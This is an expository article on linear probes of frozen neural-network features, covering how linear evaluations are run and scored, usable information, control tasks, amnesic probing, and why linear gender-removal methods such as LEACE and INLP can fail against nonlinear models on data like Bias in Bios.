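# Linear Probe Evaluation and the Problem of Extending Linear Debiasing to Nonlinear Models

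## Background: frozen features, linear readers and concept removal

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the numbers a neural network computes for its inputs, to find out what information those numbers contain. If a weighted sum of the numbers for a photograph of a bird is enough to predict its species, the numbers contain the species in an easily accessible form. Researchers have used probe accuracy since about 2015, and in computer vision it is now a standard measure of networks that learned without labels. Researchers also use linear classifiers as the standard for removing information. They change the numbers so that no linear classifier can predict a given attribute from them, such as a person's gender, and there are formulas proven to do this. Neither practice establishes what a nonlinear model could extract from the same numbers.

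### Features and the models that use them

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a feature vector, representation or embedding. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) uses a 50-layer network that turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The language model BERT produces one vector for each piece of a text and one for a marker at the text's start, and researchers often use the marker's vector to represent the whole text. Nobody decides in advance what each number means, because the numbers depend on weights set during training.

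An encoder is frozen when its weights stay fixed while another model trains on its features. In fine-tuning, the encoder's weights change too. With a frozen encoder, one pass over the data can supply all the vectors the second model needs. *CanViT* (2026) describes training linear probes this way for five encoders from Meta's DINOv3 family, using stored feature vectors without loading images or running the encoder again.

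A linear predictor computes b + Wx, where x is the feature vector, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one offset per class. This gives each class a score, and the predictor picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the class. Suppose an encoder describes four biographies by two features each. The two women's biographies have features (4, 0) and (2, 4), and the two men's have (1, 1) and (1, 3). With W = (1, 0) and b = −1.5, the women's scores are 2.5 and 0.5 and the men's are both −0.5, so the predictor classifies all four correctly. On a plot of the two features, the points where the score is zero form a straight line between the women's points and the men's.

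A multilayer perceptron (MLP) can learn a nonlinear decision boundary. Chen and colleagues write the simplest kind as W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, in their case the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without σ, the two matrices would multiply into one and the MLP would be a linear predictor. An MLP can be very small compared with the encoder that supplies its features. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) uses a nonlinear classifier with about 2.1 million trainable parameters on a frozen encoder with seven billion. The classifier passes 4,096 features through a smooth variant of the ReLU, reduces them to 512 numbers and maps those to the labels.

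### Losses, covariances and projections

Training uses a loss to measure how wrong a prediction is. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum, then takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the loss is 0.13 if the first class is correct and 2.13 if the second is. When two classes are equally common, a predictor that ignores the features and always gives the same probabilities can at best reach a loss of log 2, about 0.69, so a useful probe must have a lower loss than this.

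A loss is convex when the loss midway between two predictions never exceeds the average of their two losses. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex. With squared error, for example, if the right answer is 0, predictions of 1 and 3 have losses of 1 and 9, which average 5, while the prediction midway between them has a loss of only 4. With a convex loss, training a linear predictor cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best, but this guarantee does not hold for an MLP.

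The other terms describe how features vary, and the four biographies can serve again.

- **Mean.** The average of the women's vectors is (3, 2), that of the men's is (1, 2), and the average of all four is (2, 2).
- **Covariance.** For two features, multiply their deviations from their means and average the products over the data. Here the products are −4, 0, 1 and −1, so the covariance is −1: where the first feature is high, the second tends to be low.
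- **Cross-covariance.** This is the same calculation between each feature and the label. With 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, it comes to 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The first feature rises with the label, and the second, on average, does not.
- **Projection matrix.** This is a square matrix that has the same effect applied twice as applied once. The matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) sets the first feature to zero and keeps the second, so (2, 4) becomes (0, 4) and then stays there. It moves each point by the shortest route, which makes it an orthogonal projection. An oblique projection moves points at a slant, for example (4, 0) to (0, 4).

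### Where linear probes came from

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names two papers from 2015, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, as perhaps the first probing studies. Both trained classifiers on word embeddings, which are feature vectors for single words, to predict grammatical and semantic properties. For *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), the vision researchers Zhang, Isola and Efros trained a network to add colour to grey photographs, a task that needs no human labels. To test whether the network had also learned about objects, they froze it and trained linear classifiers on each of its convolutional layers to name the object in the picture. They used a network trained on object labels as a ceiling for comparison.

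Seven months later, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the word "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a linear classifier to the features of every layer without letting the classifiers affect the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the probe's error fell almost without interruption from 99% on the raw input to 31% on the deepest layer they measured.

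That result is possible because depth makes information easier to use. Each layer can only transform what the previous layer supplies, so information about the picture can be lost but never gained. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion. A printout of the image file's bytes contains the same information as the picture, but only the picture would help a person on the savannah in time. Later work defined the concept of usable information to capture this difference. Alain and Bengio also show that a low probe error does not prove learning. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, passing the images through layers with random weights lowered the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

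By 2020, linear evaluation was established in self-supervised vision, where networks learn from images without labels. Chen and colleagues call it "widely used", cite the colourisation paper among its sources, and treat the probe's test accuracy as a proxy for feature quality. Their own method reached 76.5% on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 trained on labels. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4%. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) still evaluates its encoders with an ordinary cross-entropy linear classifier on frozen features.

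### The gender direction

Linear concept removal began with word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a public set of 300-dimensional word vectors learned from Google News articles. Differences between these vectors behave like relations between words. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

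Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, but one direction accounts for most of their variation. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this as the gender direction and represented it by a vector g of length 1. To neutralise a word vector w, they subtracted its component along g, which gives w − (w·g)g, and rescaled the result to length 1. With g = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the component is 0.6, the remainder is (0, 0.8), and the new vector is (0, 1). They applied this only to words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and not to gendered words such as "grandfather". They credit Schmidt with a simpler version from 2015, which aimed to remove gender from the embedding entirely.

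Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 automatically generated she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the correction and 6% after it, while the score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0. These tests measure how the vectors behave in analogies and word comparisons, but they do not establish that a classifier trained on the corrected vectors would fail to recover gender. Later work aimed to make such classifiers fail. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that provably prevents any linear predictor from recovering the removed concept.

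### Bias in Bios

Many of the removal experiments use the dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Bias in Bios*. They searched sixteen web crawls for English texts that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which left 397,340 short biographies with a median length of about 72 tokens. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. The researchers used the pronouns to assign a binary gender label, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

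The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography without its first sentence, which would reveal it. For example, the classifier must predict "nurse" from a degree at Lehigh University and years of experience in "weight loss surgery, patient support, education, and diabetes". The biographies are split into 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing.

The effect of gender on the predictions is easiest to see with surgeons. A linear classifier that was given only which words occur in each biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter relying on it would have seen a greater gender imbalance than already existed. The difference between the two recognition rates, called the true positive rate gap, became a common measure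 of bias on this dataset.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", which narrowed the gaps but did not close them. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, where guessing gives 50%, a linear classifier on word occurrences still predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy, and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%. The extra 2.7 points may not be due to nonlinearity, because the two models also received the text in different forms. The experiment does show that gender is spread over many ordinary words, so deleting a few cannot remove it. The later studies therefore work on features. They run each biography through a frozen BERT, take the marker's vector, and try to remove gender from it while keeping the profession.

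### Readers that are not linear

A linear probe gives a lower bound on what a more flexible model could do with the same features, and the gap can be large. *DINOv3* reports results for both kinds of model, using one frozen encoder, on ADE20k, a dataset for dividing a scene into labelled regions. A linear predictor scored 55.9 out of 100 for overlap with the true regions, and a decoder with 927 million trainable parameters scored 62.6. The decoder also had additional training data and larger images, so its nonlinearity does not account for the whole difference. Still, *DINOv3* states that lightweight tests are not enough to evaluate the encoder's full potential.

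An underestimate of this sort is a minor problem for an evaluation, but it may defeat the purpose of a removal. In the example of the four biographies, the projection from above leaves only the second feature, which puts the women at 0 and 4 and the men at 1 and 3. Both groups have a mean of 2, so the cross-covariance with gender is zero, and no linear predictor can beat a constant answer under cross-entropy or any other convex loss. This guarantee applies to the loss and not to accuracy, since a threshold set by hand at 3.5 would still classify three of the four correctly. An MLP with two hidden units, max(0, x − 2) and max(0, 2 − x), can recover gender without error. The two units sum to the distance from 2, which is 2 for both women and 1 for both men.

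Real features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and experiments are needed to find out whether they contain anything like this. The later model may also be trained for a task other than predicting gender. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) consider someone who removes gender from a language model's features, trains a sentiment classifier on the result, and expects its predictions to be free of gender information. That expectation rests on a guarantee about linear predictors of gender, and how far it holds depends on what the downstream model can compute from the remaining features.

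## How a linear evaluation is run and what its score measures

A linear evaluation produces one score, usually the percentage of test images that a linear probe classifies correctly. This score depends on the encoder, but also on how the researcher pools and normalises the features, how many labels the probe trains on, and how many settings the researcher tries before reporting the best.

### The protocol

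*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a linear evaluation. The paper compares vision transformers that learned by predicting hidden parts of images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes one vector per patch, and often one more for a "class token" that represents the whole image. The paper evaluates such an encoder on ImageNet as follows.

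1. **Freeze the encoder.** One pass of each image through it can then serve many probes at once.
2. **Choose a layer and a pooling.** Lowe and colleagues take the last layer. They train one set of probes on the average of the patch vectors and another on the class token.
3. **Normalise.** They apply batch normalisation to the patch average, which rescales each feature using its mean and variance over many images. They apply layer normalisation to the class token, which rescales each vector using the mean and variance of its own entries.
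4. **Fit the linear head.** The head trains with cross-entropy for 20 passes over the training set, on images that the researchers randomly crop, flip and recolour.
5. **Sweep the settings.** They try five learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. This makes 25 probes of each type.
6. **Report a held-out score.** They report the accuracy of the best of the 25 on images that no probe trained on.

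A "linear probe" may not be linear in the frozen features, depending on the normalisation used in step 3. At test time, batch normalisation shifts and scales every image's features by the same amounts, so the whole predictor stays linear. Layer normalisation divides each vector by its own spread, which is not a linear operation, so a guarantee about linear predictors does not automatically cover a probe that uses it.

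Step 6 also has a weakness, because it scores the best probe on the same images used to select it. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the resulting bias is probably a fraction of a percentage point, but it could be larger on small datasets. Lowe and colleagues take more care with those. For a benchmark of 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each, they choose the settings by training on 800 images and validating on 200, retrain on all 1,000, and only then use the test set.

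The choice of pooling can affect the score more than the choice of encoder. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. A small DINO encoder scored 62.4% when the probe used the patch average and 76.1% when it used the class token. Lowe and colleagues therefore report the better of the two scores for each encoder.

Lowe and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the protocol as a whole by re-implementing a different linear evaluation, the one I-JEPA's developers had used. I-JEPA, one of their baselines, hides regions of an image and trains the network to predict the features of those regions. Its evaluation trains linear heads for 50 passes in batches of 16,384 images, with a different optimiser. There are 24 heads, one for each combination of input (the last layer or the last four layers joined together), batch normalisation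 (with or without), three learning rates and two strengths of weight decay. The score is the accuracy of the best head.

The encoders were the same in both evaluations, but their scores changed by different amounts. The small I-JEPA encoder rose from 52.4% to 59.2%, while Bootleg, the method that Lowe and colleagues propose, rose only from 70.4% to 71.7%. Some rankings also reversed. Among the large encoders, data2vec 2.0 scored below a masked autoencoder under the first protocol (72.7% to 75.5%) and above it under the second (77.9% to 76.9%). The two protocols differ in several ways, so we cannot tell from this experiment which detail caused the change. The option of joining four layers is an obvious candidate, since it gives the head four times as many features.

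Bootleg still led I-JEPA by 7 to 13 points when the protocol changed. A smaller lead may disappear in a second training run. When Lowe and colleagues trained the small I-JEPA encoder with three random seeds, its probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

Sometimes the head is not linear. *Self-Supervised Learning by Curvature Alignment* (Ghojogh, Sepanj and Fieguth, 2025) reports "linear evaluation" scores of up to 98.4% on handwritten digits and 76.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It describes the classifier as a linear layer "with one hidden layer and batch normalization". A hidden layer normally includes a nonlinear function, which would make the classifier an MLP. The comparison within the paper is still fair because every method gets the same head, but the 76.5% would not be directly comparable to a true linear probe's score from another paper.

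### Usable information

Accuracy records how often a probe is right. To express how much a probe can learn about a label from the features, researchers use a quantity that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced under the name predictive V-information. Here V stands for a family of predictors, for example all linear classifiers that output probabilities. For a label Z and features X, the definition is

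I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X).

The first term, H_V(Z), is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can reach without the features. The second term, H_V(Z|X), is the lowest that any predictor in V can reach with them. Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore the features, as a linear classifier does when its weights are zero, so usable information is never negative.

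Suppose the label is a person's gender and half the people are women. Without features, the best prediction is 50% for each gender, which has a loss of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits on held-out data, the estimate of linearly usable information is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits. A probe trained on limited data has a loss at least as high as the best linear classifier's, so apart from luck in the test sample, the true value is at least 0.6 bits.

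Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness, the condition that removal methods aim for, as the same quantity being close to zero. This quantity describes only what a family of predictors could extract from the features. Control tasks and causal tests address what the network learned and whether it uses the label.

For a linear classifier with an offset for each class, usable information cannot exceed the mutual information I(X;Z), which is the same difference with no restriction on the predictor. The first term is the same in both, because the offsets alone can reproduce the frequency of each class. The second term is lowest for a predictor that outputs the true probability of each class given the features. A linear classifier's average loss is at least that high, so subtracting it leaves a difference that is at most as large. In the example, the features therefore carry at least 0.6 bits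 about gender and may carry the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which features encode a label in a highly nonlinear form, so the mutual information is high and the usable information is low.

Usable information is not a lower bound on mutual information for every family. Xu and colleagues show that for linear regression with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information equals the variance that the regression explains. If the regression predicts people's heights, recording them in centimetres instead of metres multiplies that variance by 10,000 but leaves the mutual information unchanged, so usable information can exceed mutual information.

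Processing the features can raise usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, someone could get as much information from it as from the plain text, but an ordinary language model can predict almost nothing from it until somebody decrypts it. The same happens with the four biographies from the background section. After the projection, the mutual information with gender is 1 bit, but the linearly usable information is zero. Once the MLP has turned the remaining feature into its distance from 2, a linear classifier can extract as close to 1 bit as its weights allow, though the mutual information is still 1 bit.

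Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing features cannot increase their mutual information with a label. *Data Checklist* (2024) says it is not a violation, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the theorem concerns mutual information, which does not increase. Processing can increase usable information, which is why the MLP could undo the linear removal in the biographies example.

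In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) measured how much the choice of probe family matters in a speech model with 24 layers. They trained probes to identify which of 76 words a recording contained and converted the losses into estimates of mutual information. The estimates were lowest for a linear probe, higher for an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, and highest when they trained all the later layers of the network as one large probe. The linear estimates peaked in the middle of the network, although the true mutual information cannot rise from one layer to the next. The later layers still contained much of the word information, but in a form that the linear probe could not use.

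Choi and colleagues treat the linear result as a poor estimate of mutual information, while Xu and colleagues would treat the same calculation as an estimate of what a limited predictor can use. The first interpretation is relevant to someone who wants to know whether the features contain any information about a label, and it is a reason to use the largest probe the data can support. The linear result is the relevant one if the downstream model is certain to be linear.

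### When accuracy and information differ

A probe can be perfectly accurate and still provide almost no information in this sense. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a classifier for two equally common classes that always gives the correct class a probability slightly above one half, so it is right every time. If that probability is 0.51, its loss is −log₂ 0.51, or 0.971 bits, and it provides only 0.029 bits of information.

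This example needs a probe whose weights are bounded or regularised. A linear classifier assigns a probability of 0.51 when its score is about 0.04. Multiplying all its weights and its offset by 100 raises the score to 4 and the probability to 0.98, and lowers the loss to 0.026 bits. The predicted labels stay the same, but the usable information rises from 0.029 to 0.97 bits. With no limit on the weights, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information for the full linear family is 1 bit. A figure of 0.029 bits would mean that weight decay, a cap on the weights or early stopping had kept the scores from growing.

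Choi and colleagues prove a related result for two equally common classes that a linear classifier can separate. If the scores of the two classes are at least d apart, the probe's estimate differs from the true mutual information by less than e^(−d). They propose the margin d as a measure of feature quality. But doubling the probe's weights doubles the margin, so it can be used to compare features only if the weights have the same limit on their size.

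The opposite case is common with overconfident probes. Suppose a probe always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.999 and is right 90% of the time. Each mistake has a loss of almost 10 bits, so the average loss is 0.998 bits and the estimated information is 0.002 bits. A probe that made the same choices with a probability of 0.9 would give an estimate of 0.53 bits. The features are the same in both cases, so the low estimate is due to the probe's overconfidence.

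Accuracy therefore puts only loose limits on information. Choi and colleagues derive upper and lower limits that depend on the number of classes and the smallest probability the probe gives to a correct answer. For two equally common classes, 90% accuracy and a smallest probability of 0.001, their formula allows −0.9 to 0.9 bits. (An estimate can be negative when a probe predicts held-out data worse than the class frequencies would.) They consider such extremes unlikely in practice and find accuracy a good proxy for information. But in the early layers of their speech model, training the later layers gave a higher information estimate and slightly lower accuracy than the linear probe did.

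Limits on the weights also matter for estimation. Xu and colleagues prove that the usable information measured on a sample is close to the true value, provided that the logarithm of every predicted probability stays between −B and B. Their bound on the error is the sum of two terms, one for the complexity of the family and one for sampling. With B = 5, 10,000 examples and 90% confidence, the sampling term alone is 0.24 natural units, or 0.35 bits, which is more than half of the 0.6 bits in the example above. The bound is very cautious, and the loss on a large held-out set is usually more informative.

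### Many labels and few

Usable information assumes the best predictor in the family, which a probe would find only with unlimited data. A real probe learns from a limited number of labels, and some features make this easier than others. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, separate the two effects. They split the test error of a linear probe into four parts:

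- **Approximation error** is what remains when the same architecture trains on labels with unlimited data.
- **Usability error** is the additional error from learning the features without labels, when the probe still has unlimited data.
- **Probe generalisation error** is the additional error from fitting the probe to a limited number of labelled examples.
- **Encoder generalisation error** is the additional error from training the encoder on a limited number of images.

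Measuring these errors directly would require training many encoders, which takes too much computation. Dubois and colleagues instead keep one encoder and change which images the probe is trained and tested on, treating the encoder's training images as if they were the whole population. They use the training error of a supervised network as the approximation error, and the amount by which the probe's training error exceeds it as the usability error. Next, they train a probe on most of these images and test it on the rest, which the encoder has seen but the probe has not. The increase in error is the probe generalisation error. The further increase when they test on entirely new images is the encoder generalisation error. They warn that the estimates can be very biased on small datasets. Adding the limitations in another order would also split the total error differently.

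They applied this to 169 encoders from seven years of research. Usability error was the largest source of error in the early years, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019. Probe generalisation has been the largest source since the method of Chen and colleagues in 2020. So the classes are usually linearly separable in the newer features, and much of the remaining error comes from the difficulty of finding the right boundary with the labels available.

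A researcher who relies only on the standard evaluation can choose an encoder that does far worse when labels are scarce. With all of ImageNet's labels, a wide ResNet-50 trained with a method called SwAV scored 76%, and a large vision transformer trained with a method called MSN scored 74%. With three labelled images per class, the SwAV encoder scored 37% and the MSN encoder scored 63%. The SwAV features have lower usability error, while the MSN features have lower probe generalisation error.

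Dubois and colleagues explain the trade-off with two extreme encoders. One gives every image the same features, so a probe learns nothing and performs equally badly on training images and new ones. The other gives every image a feature of its own, so a probe can memorise the training set but cannot generalise at all. Real encoders fall between these extremes, and the trade-off usually holds, though some design choices reduce both errors. In none of the five categories of encoder they list was the best encoder with all labels also the best with three labels per class.

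### Other heads, fine-tuning and changes of rank

Researchers also test the same encoders with several other classifiers, including k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN), which trains no weights. k-NN finds the training images whose features are most similar to those of the test image and predicts its label by a vote among their labels, so its accuracy depends on which images the encoder places close together. A linear probe can learn to ignore directions that are irrelevant to the label, even if they account for most of the distance between images. On the averaged patch features of a base-size data2vec 2.0 encoder, k-NN scored 23.3% and a linear probe scored 62.2%.

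An MLP head can also use information that is present but not linearly separable. An attention-pooling head replaces the fixed average over patches with a learned weighted average, so it can recover information that a plain average would dilute, such as a small object in one corner. The version that Lowe and colleagues use most also includes an MLP, so its advantage over a linear probe comes from both better pooling and nonlinearity. Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, so the score depends on how good the encoder's weights are as a starting point, not only on what the frozen features contained.

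The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of five base-size encoders, as measured by Lowe and colleagues. For k-NN and the linear probe, it gives the higher accuracy from the two pooling methods.

| Encoder | k-NN | Linear probe | Attention pooling with MLP | Fine-tuned, all labels | Fine-tuned, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 46.0 | 67.2 | 76.0 | 82.7 | 55.9 |
| CrossMAE | 46.5 | 65.5 | 75.6 | 82.9 | 52.3 |
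| data2vec 2.0 | 41.2 | 62.2 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 58.9 |
| I-JEPA | 55.0 | 67.0 | 72.4 | 82.7 | 61.9 |
| Bootleg | 72.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 | 70.5 |

The masked autoencoder (MAE), introduced in 2022, made the difference between linear probing and fine-tuning familiar in computer vision. It hides about three quarters of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct their pixels. The base-size MAE in the table gains 15.5 points from fine-tuning. Lowe and colleagues found that a frozen large MAE reached 75.5% with a linear probe and 79.5% with attention pooling. Their claim that such models "cannot reasonably be used without fine-tuning" is stronger than these results support.

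In the table, data2vec 2.0 is last by linear probe but second after fine-tuning with all labels. I-JEPA is second by k-NN and tied for last after fine-tuning. These reversals need some caution because only 1.2 points separate the best and worst encoders after fine-tuning with all labels, and the fine-tuning used a recipe that MAE's developers recommend. The last-place result for data2vec 2.0 also depends on the probe, since it scored 68.1% under I-JEPA's linear protocol, slightly ahead of CrossMAE. Fine-tuning itself can also fail. With the same recipe, the large data2vec 2.0 encoder collapsed to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, but it reached 73.2% when Lowe and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1% of the labels with a learning rate chosen from five.

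Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, found larger changes outside vision. They trained the same small transformer with seven self-supervised methods and tested it on classification, forecasting and anomaly detection. One method, LeJEPA, had the highest accuracy on five of nine classification datasets with a linear probe, but on only two after fine-tuning. In forecasting, a denoising encoder did worse than an untrained encoder when both had a linear head. With a small MLP head, the denoising encoder had the lowest error of all the methods on most datasets.

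They also compared every pretrained encoder with an untrained one. In classification, the pretrained encoder did better in 46% of comparisons under linear probing and 67% under fine-tuning. The baselines differ, since linear probing uses frozen random features and fine-tuning uses a network trained from scratch. Still, a researcher who ran only the linear probes would have concluded that pretraining was not worth the effort for classification, even though it usually helped under fine-tuning. In forecasting, pretraining rarely helped under either protocol. The pretrained encoder did better in 18% of comparisons under linear probing and 9% under fine-tuning.

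The ranking of encoders can change with the dataset even when the head stays linear. In *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication*, Zaher, Moummad and colleagues (2026) train an encoder by having one network predict a 256-bit code that another network produces for the same image. In one variant, every ten passes over the data, they reset the layers that produce the code. This variant had the best linear probe score of four encoders on ImageNet, 77.8%, and also the best k-NN and image retrieval scores. It had the worst linear probe score on all four specialised collections, which contained images of birds, food, wildlife and plants. On the wildlife images it reached 29.7%, while the variant without resets, which had scored 76.7% on ImageNet, reached 53.2%. Zaher and colleagues suggest that the resets tie the features more closely to the images the encoder trained on. After the variant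 with resets trained for ten more passes on the wildlife images without labels, its probe accuracy there rose to 49.0%.

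## What a high or a low probe score establishes

A probe score measures how well one kind of classifier can predict a label from one set of features. Researchers often want to conclude more, for example that a network learned grammar during training, or that it uses a person's gender when it predicts their profession. Such conclusions need further experiments, and most experiments of this kind have used language models and grammatical labels.

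### Whether the encoder learned the concept

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may be due to what the probe learned from its labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a real task and a control task. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever that word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. No encoder could have learned these random tags beforehand, so a probe can only predict them by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity.

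The experiments used features from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags could therefore come from memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, while its accuracy on the real tags fell only to 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most common way to limit the complexity of such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

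Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real labels, and it can result from the task itself. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and for its inflection (past tense). Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the dictionary form, although probes predicted the dictionary form very accurately from the early layers. Li and Subramani attribute that accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But a word's spelling almost always determines its dictionary form, so learning the real labels is much like learning the control labels, and we would expect low selectivity whatever the encoder had learned.

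Control accuracy depends on the features as well as the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov trained the same MLP on the random tags at each layer of ELMo. Its accuracy was 96.3% on the input layer, where each word's vector doesn't yet depend on context, and 89.4% on the second layer above it, where the word's identity is harder to extract. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection to judging probes by control accuracy. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments point to the opposite conclusion.

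Control tasks are still useful for excluding a specific shortcut. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained an MLP to extract the colour of an object from six language models. The right answer was among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but this is not convincing because the control probe managed 88% to 99%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control to exclude a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other on a scale where chance is 0.5 and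 a perfect probe scores 1.

Another baseline is an encoder with random weights. The digit experiment by Alain and Bengio showed that random layers can improve a probe's score, and Voita and Titov found the same in language. They kept ELMo's trained input layer and replaced every layer above it with random matrices, so the comparison tests only the effect of training the upper layers. On part-of-speech tagging, an MLP probe scored 91.3% on the input layer, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. Most of the improvement over the input layer therefore needed no training of the upper layers. On naming the type of a phrase, the corresponding scores were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%, so training contributed much more.

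A trained encoder may not have learned grammar even if a probe scores higher on it than on a random encoder. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small MLPs to predict a word's neighbours from that word's vector alone, choosing among 8,282 words. The probe predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time from BERT's third layer, and the previous word 51.2% of the time from the second layer. At the input layer, accuracy on neighbouring words was only 6% to 12%. A probe could use the information about neighbouring words in the later layers to infer grammar that the encoder hasn't learned, for example by learning that the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective.

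Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that none of the usual baselines excludes this explanation. In a control task, neighbouring words don't help the probe predict the labels. A random encoder does mix the neighbours into each vector, but training may make the vectors record them better without the encoder learning any grammar. The paper's experiment does not establish that probes rely on neighbouring words, but it makes "the encoder learned parts of speech" hard to defend on the basis of a score. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest a more modest reading, that a score reflects how helpful the features are for learning the task. Vision researchers use linear evaluation in the same way when they compare encoders.

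### Whether the model uses the concept

A network may compute something that its later layers ignore. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a network uses a property by removing it from the features and measuring how much worse the network performs its ordinary task. The paper applies this test to BERT, whose task is to predict words.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the features.
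2. Project the features so that this classifier's weights no longer pick up anything.
3. Repeat with new classifiers until the accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered features to the rest of the network and measure how often it predicts the right word.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Any damage to the features could harm the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows their results for BERT's last layer, with all accuracies in per cent.

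| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words predicted, unaltered | Words predicted, random removal | Words predicted, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
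| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe predicts a property and how much the model relies on that property to predict words. Probes detected the start and end of phrases well above the baseline, yet removing this information did not lower the model's word-prediction accuracy. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for removing random directions. With only six properties, however, the study could have detected only a very strong correlation.

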